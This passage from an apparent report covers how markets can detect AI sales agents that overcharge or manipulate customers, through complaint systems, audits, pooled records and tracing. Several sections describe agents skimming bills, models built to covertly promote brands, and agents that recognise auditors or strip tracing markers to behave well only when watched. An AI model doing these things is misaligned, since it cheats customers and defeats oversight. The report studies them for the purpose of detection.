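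### Losses that nobody reports

The biggest weakness of any complaint system is that people don't report losses they don't notice. People with weaker agents in Project Deal, for example, didn't notice their losses.

Complaint counts can make an honest seller look worse than an exploitative one. Suppose an honest roaster delivers 5% of its 1,000 orders late, and 40% of the affected customers complain, so it gets 20 reports. A second roaster overcharges by 50 cents on each of 1,000 bills. If 1% of its customers notice and half of those complain, it gets five reports and keeps nearly $500.

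Conspicuous failures can be detected with much less statistical analysis. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse conspiracy theories. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The paper notes that many serious faults affect fewer people or make less entertaining posts.

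Public records of AI failures also favour conspicuous cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage rather than complaints from victims. Only 48 of the database's 962 incidents had an official response from someone involved. The paper also found tentative evidence that organisations receive fuller responses than individual users when an AI system harms them. A café that lost 50 cents would probably get neither news coverage nor a response.

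### False reports and silent victims

A rival can file false complaints against an honest seller. If eight of the month's 200 reports concern the roaster, seven invented ones would raise its share from 4% to just over 7%. An exploiter can also hide by inventing complaints about others. If 24 of the 200 reports concern it, 143 false reports about other sellers would bring its share below 7%. A marketplace could make both tactics more expensive by accepting reports only from customers with a recorded purchase.

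Dai and colleagues show how false reports weaken the conclusion. Let *t* be the rate at which a seller's harmed customers complain and *f* the rate at which its unharmed customers do, both relative to the average rate of reporting. If *t* is greater than *f*, a β-fold excess of reports implies that

share of customers harmed ≥ (β − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

If β is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, the seller has harmed at least half of its customers. If *f* is 1.4 instead, the same values of β and *t* show only that it has harmed at least a sixth of them.

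Some victims stay silent because complaining takes time, or because they don't know they can. Others depend on the seller. A café with only one local roaster may fear losing its supply if it complains. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, studies of existing systems find that different groups report different problems at different rates. A seller whose customers are unusually reluctant to complain will therefore look better than it is.

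The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. But a bank that refunds each customer who complains can keep overcharging the rest. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, although Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing them together. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, exists to find vaccines that are reported abnormally often.

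### Agents that file their own reports

One remedy is to make reporting easier. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest offering a report button after every interaction. A buyer's AI agent could also file reports automatically, though they did not test this. An agent doesn't tire of filling in forms, and if all buyers' agents follow the same rule, customers will differ less in how readily they report.

But the agent still has to decide what to report. Suppose every café's agent reports any bill above $113, an amount that an honest roaster's bills exceed 5% of the time. If a roaster skims $2.50, its bills will exceed that amount 9% of the time. If this roaster has 4% of the dealings and everyone else is honest, it will receive about 7% of the reports. The marketplace could eventually detect this excess, even though few individual cafés could tell that their roaster was skimming.

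A 50-cent skim would trigger reports on only 5.7% of bills, which is hard to distinguish from the rate under honest trading. The agent filing the reports also needs a correct benchmark, and it can't report a gearbox fault that the seller never mentioned. Automatic filing would also make false reports easier to file, since a dishonest operator could run thousands of agents that complain about its rivals.

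### Waiting for a second complaint

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose an allegation escrow for victims who are afraid to complain alone. A victim gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until someone else complains about the same person and then forwards both complaints to the authorities. Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment, where a lone accuser may face retaliation or disbelief.

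An escrow can also help people who aren't sure that anyone wronged them, because a match shows that someone else objected to similar conduct. Matching complaints are more credible when neither person knew about the other's complaint, since neither could have copied it. However, some people who would have complained openly may use the escrow instead, and their complaints may never match another. A one-time offender is then less likely to be investigated. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let victims complain directly at any time.

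Callisto runs an escrow of this kind for survivors of sexual assault at US colleges. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports early results from 13 universities. Survivors who visited the site were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. Visitors may already have been more inclined to report, so the escrow may not explain the whole difference. In a later two-year pilot, 15% of the entries submitted for matching had a match.

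Two matching complaints are much weaker evidence in a market, because an honest seller deals with so many people. Suppose the roaster has 400 customers and each has a 1% chance of mistakenly accusing it during the year. The chance of at least two complaints is 91%. Requiring at least ten complaints would reduce the chance of reaching the threshold by mistake to less than 1%, but a seller with 4,000 customers would need a higher threshold. Arun and colleagues let each complainant choose a threshold, and suggest that someone accusing a powerful employer might want 50 or more. A marketplace could instead set the threshold according to the seller's number of dealings, as the test by Dai and colleagues does.

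Escrows also depend on stable identities. Callisto matches entries by details such as a phone number, an email address or a social media account. If a sales agent changes its name between victims, the victims' complaints will match only when the escrow records who operates the agent.

The accused may also file a fake complaint against itself to find out whether real ones exist. Arun and colleagues try to deter this by attaching a real identity to every complaint and revealing it to the authorities after a match. A marketplace would have to verify the person or company behind each complaining agent, because an operator can easily create more agents.

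Most customers who are overcharged a small amount, though, stay quiet because complaining takes time, not because they are afraid. Someone who won't spend 20 minutes disputing a $7 charge has no more reason to spend 20 minutes filing a confidential complaint. An escrow would be more useful to a café that depends on its roaster, especially if the café's agent could report suspected exploitation to it automatically.

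### Rules that count one incident at a time

Governments also collect reports of harm, but the legal definition of an incident can exclude small, repeated losses. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from "a single incident". The AI conduct this definition covers includes theft by false pretence without meaningful human oversight.

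An AI agent that took $8 from each of 130 million customers would take more than $1 billion. The state might learn of this only if the thefts counted as one incident rather than 130 million. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found no provision in SB 53 for adding incidents together.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must report major failures of their computer systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) treats smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major one. Firms must check for this every month. The stated reason is that recurring incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

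Suppose a fault in a bank's payment service overcharges 60,000 of its two million clients in January and another 50,000 in March. An incident in a critical service normally counts as major if it meets two thresholds. One is repeated complaints from different clients, and another is harm to more than 100,000 clients. If clients complain both times, each incident alone meets only the complaints threshold. Together the incidents affect 110,000 clients and meet both thresholds, so the bank must report them.

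| | SB 53 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Banks and other financial firms |
| Small incidents with a shared cause | No provision for adding them together | Count as one if they meet the criteria jointly |
| Complaints from outside | The public may submit reports, which the state may review but doesn't have to | Repeated client complaints count towards a major incident |

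SB 53 is meant to warn the state of catastrophes, and DORA covers technical failures rather than unfair dealing, so the comparison isn't a reason to apply DORA's thresholds to AI developers. DORA's method of adding incidents together is easier to transfer. The EU already uses a nearly identical clause, *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), in cybersecurity rules outside finance.

The EU's AI Act partly recognises repeated harm. Its definition of a "widespread infringement", quoted in draft guidelines by the European Commission (2025), can cover one operator that repeats the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. But according to the guidelines, the Act creates no duty to report incidents that aren't serious.

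Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. One involved sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the whole series scored four or five. The criteria caught the case because they grouped incidents with a shared root cause.

Grouping incidents is harder when nobody knows the cause. DORA requires only an "apparent" root cause, so a firm doesn't need proof before it groups them. However, the firm does the grouping itself, and it can't include overcharges that neither it nor its clients have noticed. The rule also doesn't combine small losses across different firms, even if they all use the same faulty agent.

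Some harms can't be divided into separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance for these harms, as banks do for fraud losses, and investigating when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. This could catch a roaster's agent that starts skimming after an update. Like any comparison with past behaviour, it would miss skimming that began with the first order. A regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit on overcharging and a way to measure losses that customers don't report.

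## What can audits find that a customer cannot?

An audit is a test of an agent or market by someone who controls the conditions or knows the right answer. It can uncover overcharges that nobody would report, because it doesn't depend on victims noticing a loss.

Auditors know what the outcome should be when they set up the deal themselves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used 9,840 simulated negotiations to compare the results of nine AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the outcome game theory predicts for rational negotiators. A model's developer was a better predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability was. A customer who deals with one agent at a time would not see that pattern. In a real market, the auditor seldom knows what a rational or fair outcome would be, but controlling the conditions can make up for this.

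### Matched tests

Suppose an auditor suspects that the roaster's sales agent charges more to cafés that have nowhere else to buy. The auditor places two orders at the same time, for the same beans and delivery area. One buyer mentions another roaster nearby, and the other says there is none. If bean prices rose that morning, both bills go up, and the difference between them stays the same. In a matched test like this, only one feature differs between the orders, so luck that affects both equally can't explain the difference in price.

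If single bills have a standard deviation of σ and the two bills in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The sample-size formula then gives the number of pairs needed to detect an extra charge of δ:

*n* = (z_α + z_β)² × 2σ²(1 − ρ)/δ².

With σ at $8, the variance of a bill is 64. Suppose bean prices and delivery costs, which both orders share, account for 60 of this, and weighing errors account for the other 4. Then ρ is 60/64, or about 0.94. With a 5% false accusation rate and 80% power, the auditor needs:

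| Extra charge to dependent cafés | Unmatched orders from each type of café | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 127 | 8 |
| $0.50 | 3,167 | 198 |

Matching cuts the number of orders an audit needs by a factor of 16. *Used Car Salesbots* compared AI bargainers in 1,280 matched pairs because differences between the bargaining scenarios would otherwise have obscured the effect of the agents' behaviour.

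A matched test reveals only differences in treatment. If the roaster adds $2.50 to every bill, both orders cost $2.50 too much and the auditor sees no difference. The auditor must also be able to change the feature being tested. Li could test slanted questions because he or she wrote the shopping assistant's instructions. Li also included cases in which the sponsored product really was the best choice, since an honest assistant will sometimes recommend a sponsor too.

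### The Instacart investigation

In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative tested prices on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, together with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 volunteers for five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In each test, volunteers joined a video call or met in a conference room and added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots of the prices but didn't buy anything. Many submissions were incomplete or wrong, which left 193 for analysis.

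Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and was as large as 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93. Only 8% of the shoppers there got the lowest total.

No customer could have discovered Instacart's price tests alone, because each saw only one ordinary-looking price per item. Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and would not say how many customers the tests had affected.

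The investigators could also rule out random glitches, because shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw matching prices on every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven such groups.

Instacart replied that it had assigned customers to these groups at random, and that neither it nor the retailers used personal data to set item prices. The investigators' results are consistent with this. They found no significant link between prices and a shopper's age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, although they had no data on past use for the Safeway shoppers. But 193 people are too few to rule out a small effect. If basket totals had a standard deviation of 2.5%, and half of the shoppers were rich and half poor, comparing the two halves would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 1%, which is roughly $1.20 on the Seattle basket.

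Establishing who chose the prices was harder. Instacart said that retailers control their base prices, but Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its costs, and had been testing how much to add. Shoppers saw these prices in the same app as Safeway's, so someone relying on the screenshots alone could easily have blamed the wrong company.

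The investigation also didn't establish that customers lost money overall. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw $4.89 for a box of Wheat Thins crackers, and the rest saw $4.69, $4.31 or $3.99. If the normal price was $4.89, nobody overpaid and 38% got a discount, but if it was $3.99, 92% overpaid. Instacart told the investigators that most customers see the standard price, which would fit a normal price of $4.89, but the investigators had no independent benchmark to check this against.

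Groundwork Collaborative estimated that a 7% price difference could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year if it kept getting the higher prices instead of the lower ones. Instacart rejected the figure because its tests were short and random, so a household that paid more for eggs one week might pay less for cereal the next. Random tests can still hurt customers if retailers use the results to raise prices for everyone. Instacart had advertised that its pricing software could increase the profit from each additional sale by 2% to 5%, though a retailer might achieve some of that by cutting prices and selling more.

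| Question | What the investigators found | Instacart's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did prices differ for the same item, store and time? | Yes | Yes, in tests |
| Who chose them? | Not established | Retailers set base prices, but Instacart tested its own markup on Target's |
| What was the purpose? | Not established | To learn how sensitive customers are to prices, and at Target to cover costs |
| Did prices depend on personal data? | No significant link | No, assignment was random |
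| Did customers spend more overall? | Not established | The $1,200 estimate is wrong |

The investigators published their results on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately and conceded that the tests had fallen short of some customers' expectations.

Instacart's pricing system showed shoppers a price they could not negotiate. To run a matched test on an agent that does negotiate, the auditor would have to give both buyers the same script apart from the one feature being tested, and repeat the conversation many times because the agent may respond differently to the same words.

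### Product advice from chatbots

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, a September 2026 audit by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, shows how large that variation is. They took 117 shopping questions that real people had asked chatbots and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, which answers some searches with an "AI Overview". They used the public websites, as a customer would.

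When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These are slight underestimates, since the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question overlapped about as little with each other as with AI Overviews' answers. Yet ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A customer who asks only once gets a confident recommendation and can't tell that it might have been different a few hours later.

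One odd recommendation is therefore poor evidence of commercial bias. Suppose a chatbot names a brand in 30% of its answers when the brand is not a sponsor and in 40% when it is. An auditor would need about 280 answers with the sponsorship and 280 without it to detect the difference with the usual error rates. An outsider also can't switch the sponsorship on and off. OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test whether the advertising affected the advice.

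Many auditors send their questions through an API, the connection that software developers use, because it is easier to automate and control than a website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested this shortcut by sending each question to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered it, then comparing the sources that the two answers displayed. The website and API had 12% of their source sites in common for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Random variation explains only part of this gap, because two answers from the same website had 26% in common for ChatGPT and 30% for Gemini. The rest may come from different models or settings, since the logged-out ChatGPT site didn't show which model was answering. An auditor who tests only the API may therefore be testing a different product from the one customers use.

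### Judging answers one at a time

An auditor could have an AI model check each answer for signs of manipulation instead of comparing many answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how well this works in *Unknown Unknowns*. They set up small language models to promote Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars, or Lenovo whenever someone asked about laptops, and to answer other questions normally. They did the same for nine other kinds of hidden intention, including false claims of expertise and emotional manipulation. This gave them about 4,000 answers, roughly half of them manipulative, each with a known correct label.

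When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for commercial manipulation, it caught 68% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. On this balanced set, 84% of its flags were correct. But if a share π of answers is manipulative, the share of correct flags is

0.68π / [0.68π + 0.13(1 − π)],

which falls quickly when manipulation is rare:

| Share of answers that are manipulative | Share of flags that are correct |
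|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

If 1% of answers were real cases, someone checking the flags would read about 20 flagged answers for each real case they found, and the model would still miss a third of the cases. For half of the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag at most 0.7% of honest answers.

Srivastav and colleagues also asked the models to look for manipulation without telling them which kind. Averaged over all ten kinds, every model became less accurate, but the results for commercial manipulation were mixed. GPT-4.1 caught more of the commercial cases than before (97%) but also flagged 32% of the honest answers, so if 1% of answers were manipulative, only 3% of its flags would be correct. Claude Opus 4 caught every case but flagged 83% of the honest answers. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 11% of the honest answers but missed 44% of the cases.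 Newer models have replaced all three, but GPT-5.4, the only newer model in this comparison, was not clearly better. Across all ten kinds, it wrongly flagged fewer honest answers than GPT-4.1 (10% versus 19%) but missed more manipulative ones (27% versus 20%).

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the test answers were blatant. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that laws against manipulative AI, such as the EU's AI Act, rely on an ability to detect it that auditors don't yet have.

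That conclusion is less discouraging for an auditor who wants to judge an assistant rather than a single answer. If 10% of an assistant's product recommendations are manipulative, GPT-4.1 would flag 18.5% of all its recommendations, compared with 13% for an honest assistant. The auditor could detect that difference with about 260 answers. If only 1% are manipulative, the auditor needs about 23,000 answers and must also know the flag rate for an honest assistant to within half a percentage point. An honest assistant that mentions many brands might exceed the benchmark rate by more than that, so here too the auditor needs a good benchmark no matter how much data is available.

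### Limits of testing from outside

A seller that recognises the auditor can behave well until the test is over. If the roaster's agent recognises half of the matched pairs and charges both buyers in each the same price, the average gap falls by half, and the auditor needs roughly four times as many pairs to detect it. If the agent recognises 90% of the pairs, the auditor needs roughly 100 times the original number.

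Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made their requests look like ordinary visits by sending them over home internet connections in the Netherlands and using a new browser profile for each chatbot question. But a new profile has no history, so this method can't show how a chatbot treats returning customers when it has data on their habits. Volunteers with histories are harder to manage, and more than half of the Instacart submissions were unusable.

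Sellers may also change their behaviour after an audit. This is often the audit's aim, but it means the results describe a system that no longer exists. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test discounts and promotions on its users. The original investigation had found signs that advertised discounts differed between shoppers. At a Safeway in Washington, every shopper could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An AI agent can change even faster, since its operator could update it the day after it passes an audit. Auditors therefore have to return without warning. They also have to test agents both separately and together, or they will miss bidders whose coordination doesn't show in any one record.

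Audits take time and money. The Instacart volunteers gave about an hour each, and a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the work at Consumer Reports. Those volunteers could see the prices before buying, but when harm appears only afterwards, auditors have to buy the service, as researchers did when they took 256 taxi rides in Athens. Eight matched pairs of coffee orders would cost about $1,600. Ending an overcharge of $2.50 per order would save one dependent café only $125 over its next 50 orders, but it would save 400 such cafés $50,000 in total. Each café would prefer that another paid for the audit, so it may never happen unless a marketplace, a trade association or a regulator arranges it. The roaster could also pay, but then the auditor would have a reason to please the roaster.

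### Access to internal records

An auditor with access to a company's records could settle questions that outsiders can't. From Instacart's logs, an auditor should be able to tell whether the company really assigned prices at random and who approved each test. With access to a chatbot's settings, an auditor could run the matched test that outsiders can't, asking the same 280 questions with a sponsorship switched on and then off. In a letter to the FTC, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that consumers often can't tell whether or how companies use personal data to set their prices.

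The FTC can demand such records. In December 2025 it ordered Instacart to provide details of its pricing software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). In October 2026 it opened a broader inquiry into personalised pricing, covering Instacart, DoorDash, Uber, Lyft, Walmart, Target and three airlines (FTC, 2026). The companies have 45 days to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices, and the FTC can ask a court to force them (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The inquiry is a study and does not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

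An earlier FTC study of firms that supply pricing tools used records to find facts that test shoppers could hardly have discovered. Fortune (2026) reports that these firms could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements to help retailers tailor prices or promotions, and that they had worked with at least 250 clients. In Europe, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that ChatGPT has been subject to rules on independent audits and data access for researchers since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large search engine.

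When the FTC released preliminary findings from the earlier study, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that premature publication could undermine trust in such studies, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Companies do have a reason to hand over as little as possible if they expect an agency to publish unfinished conclusions. But Ferguson evidently does not object to access itself. He now chairs the FTC, and Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that he thinks consumers deserve to know if firms use their data to work out the most they would pay.

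Regulators may also publish too little. TechSpot points out that the FTC has never released a full report from the earlier study. If only the regulator sees the evidence, buyers can't use it to choose whom to deal with.

Companies can also object that their pricing rules are trade secrets and that their logs contain customers' private messages. Publishing a pricing rule could help rivals coordinate their prices. An auditor bound to secrecy could avoid most of these problems by publishing the findings without the records. But detailed findings can also be misused. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use even their outside measurements to push products into chatbots' recommendations.

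Finally, records may not show why an AI agent made a decision. For each question, ChatGPT's API retrieved an average of 37 web pages and cited about three, but neither list shows which pages influenced the answer. The company also decides what to log and could leave things out. Auditors can check the logs by making test purchases. If a log lists eggs at $3.99 but the test shopper's screenshot shows $4.79, the auditor knows not to trust the log.

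## What does pooling the records of many dealings add?

A company logs its dealings, but each customer also has the order, the bill and the messages. An evidence pool is a shared store of such records, to which many parties contribute whether or not they suspect anything.

A complaint file contains only the dealings that someone thought had gone wrong, while a pool also includes ordinary orders. The pool therefore supplies a denominator (the number of orders each seller filled) and a benchmark. If other roasters' customers pay an average of $100 and this roaster's customers pay $102.50, the pool shows the difference even if nobody has complained. Pooling also provides far more dealings to test than any one café has.

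A useful record needs enough detail to match one dealing with another:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 10 kg of a named grade of beans, delivered | Finding comparable dealings |
| Terms offered and agreed | Advertised at $92, agreed at $98 | Finding charges added after the offer |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | Separating an overcharge from a rise in bean prices |
| Agent | Name, operator and payment account | Bringing one seller's dealings together |
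| Outcome | $108 charged, beans two days late | Measuring the loss |

Recording both the offer and the final charge helps when every seller cheats in the same way. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, comparing sellers would not reveal the cheating, but each record would show a bill well above the advertised price. Records can also expose what sellers left out if buyers later add how their purchases turned out. If one dealer's vans need new gearboxes far more often than similar vans, the dealer may be hiding faults.

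### Taxi detours

A taxi passenger who suspects a detour can check a map, but the driver may have been avoiding a closed road. To address this problem, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, used Uber trips in New York as a benchmark for taxi trips. They paired only trips that started within 15 minutes of each other, near the same intersection, on the same street and in the same direction of traffic. The drop-offs had to match as closely, and at airports the terminal had to be the same. Records from the first half of 2016 yielded 90,431 usable pairs.

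On airport routes where both taxi and Uber drivers charged by distance, taxis drove 8% further than Ubers, which added about $2 to an average ten-mile trip. There was no such gap on trips between Manhattan and JFK airport, where taxis charged a flat $52 and drivers gained nothing from a longer route. Poor navigation can't easily explain this, since it should matter at least as much on the JFK trips, which were longer. The detours didn't save time, and taxi drivers who moved to Uber began taking more efficient routes.

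Passengers complained about only one taxi trip in 6,356, so a complaint file would have missed nearly all of this.

The benchmark was imperfect. In the journal version of *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021) found signs that Uber drivers also took longer airport routes when high demand had raised fares. Uber supplied its own trip data, and one of the three researchers worked for the company.

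The 2016 records also could not show which taxi drivers were responsible, because the city had removed driver identifiers to protect privacy. The ratio of taxi to Uber distance had a standard deviation of 0.15 across all pairs, so with identifiers, about 22 matched airport trips per driver would have been enough to detect an average detour of 8% with the usual error rates.

### Uber's share of the fare

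Sometimes one side of a deal can't see the price. Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each UK fare. In early 2023 it began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately in London. Drivers don't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

UK law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with a non-profit that requested these files for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In the year after the change, Uber's median share rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. The drivers were volunteers and may not be typical, and a larger share does not prove exploitation. But because the records came from Uber's own systems, Uber could not easily dispute them.

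Workers with only anecdotes are easier to dismiss. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *FairFare* that ride-hailing companies often reject drivers' screenshots as cherry-picked. The researchers worked with a Colorado union to build a tool that collected records of more than 76,000 trips, and organisers said the tool helped them win a state transparency law. But the trips came from only 45 drivers, and more trips by the same drivers would not make the sample more representative.

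### The law merchant

Researchers and campaigners ran these pools for a particular purpose. A permanent pool needs traders to consult it and add to it as a matter of routine. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model how medieval merchants might have done this under the law merchant, a commercial code that merchants developed themselves. In the model, no two traders ever meet twice. An honest deal earns each of them 1, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns *T*, which is more than 1. Each dealing has six steps:

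1. Each trader can pay *Q* to ask a judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can appeal to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only if it made the query in step 1.
4. If the appeal is valid, the judge awards damages of *J*.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay, since nobody can force it to.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment.

Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or has skipped the query. A trader therefore makes the query to protect itself, and by doing so helps to enforce the boycott. A victim appeals if the damages at least cover the cost, so *J* must be no less than *C*. Let *f*(*J*) be what it costs the cheat to pay the damages, and *d* the present value of 1 earned in the next deal. Traders stay honest, and would pay any judgment against them, if

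(1 − *Q*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ *T* − 1.

The left-hand side is the value of all future honest trade, which the cheat would lose by not paying. The right-hand side is what it gained by cheating.

Suppose an honest deal earns $1, cheating earns $7, a query costs a third of a dollar and an appeal costs $3. Half of any payment is lost in transfer, so a cheat must spend $6 to give its victim $3. This payment cancels the cheat's $6 gain over an honest deal and covers the victim's appeal. If *d* is 0.9, future trade is worth $6, just enough to make the payment worthwhile for the cheat. If the traders dealt less often, *d* would be lower and the system would fail.

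The judge in this model always finds out who cheated, so the model explains why victims would come forward but not how a café could prove a skim. The judge also keeps records only of unpaid judgments, which can't provide a benchmark.

Judges may also be corrupt. A judge could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to invent a judgment against them. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist such threats if they expect that paying once will lead to further demands. They think it is harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a cheat's record.

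Historians also dispute whether private judges did this job at the Champagne fairs, a trading centre that helped inspire the model. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public courts enforced contracts there. By the 1260s, officials called fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. They also used boycotts, and once threatened to exclude everyone from Artois after a toll-keeper there imprisoned a merchant. But the wardens had state power behind them, which a private pool for AI agents would lack.

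### Pooling records that nobody can read

Businesses may refuse to join a pool that exposes their prices. Employers in Boston promised payroll data for a study of pay gaps, then held back because they feared legal and commercial trouble. The outside organisations that might have held the data feared lawsuits too. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) describes how Boston University solved this problem with secure multi-party computation, which calculates a joint result without revealing anyone's data.

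In a simple version, three cafés want to know their average bill. Each splits its bill into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true amount, and sends one number to each of two servers:

| | True bill | First server receives | Second server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | $100 | $731 | −$631 |
| Café B | $104 | −$212 | $316 |
| Café C | $108 | $455 | −$347 |
| Total | $312 | $974 | −$662 |

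The servers share only their totals, which add up to $312, so the average is $104. Neither server can work out any café's bill unless the two collude. In Boston, the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, could in theory collude, but they would risk damaging their reputations and facing legal liability.

Women in Greater Boston earned 88 cents in 2025 for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). The study now covers 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of the area's workforce. It doesn't disclose which employers have the widest gaps, and the council's director says employers trust it to "not point fingers at them".

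That is a serious drawback for partner choice, since a café needs to know which roaster to avoid. An encrypted pool could calculate an average for each roaster instead, but contributors would have to agree to this first. In Boston, the university's programmers must prepare any new calculation before a session begins. An investigator who noticed something odd could not check the individual records.

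### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even pooled records that name sellers may contain only the names their agents chose. Evidence of who is behind an agent is split among three parties. The café has the bill and the messages. The marketplace knows which account listed the beans and received the money. The model vendor, the company that hosts the agent's language model, has logs showing what the model read and wrote and which customer's account it ran on, but it can't see the sale.

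*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this split. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent but could not tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

They propose a way for an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, to ask vendors for help. In the café's case, a query would travel like this:

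1. The café reports the sales agent to the marketplace's abuse team.
2. The team plants a marker, such as a unique order reference, in a message that the agent will read, and notes the time.
3. The team sends the marker and a narrow time window to each vendor taking part.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The team never sees unrelated sessions.
5. A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can then warn or suspend the account itself, or return the results to the team for investigation or legal action.

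In tests where agents passed messages to the model unchanged, the search found every reference code. But agents that summarise messages or transcribe speech can lose a code by accident, and a dishonest operator could remove it.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning and style, which survive rewording better but cause false matches. In one setting, the search found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. With 10,000 other conversations in the time window, a vendor would get about 150 false matches. A stricter setting would cut them to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. Such a match is a lead for the vendor to check and shouldn't be enough to suspend an account.

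The method doesn't work on agents whose operators host their own models. It can also fail to identify the seller, because the account may belong to a software firm that runs sales agents for hundreds of shops. Tracing normally requires another dealing with the suspect, since someone has to plant the marker. But Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough piece of text will serve as a marker if it is unique within the time window. A pool that kept order numbers and exact times might therefore let vendors trace past sales while they still had the logs.

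### Free riders, fakes and false names

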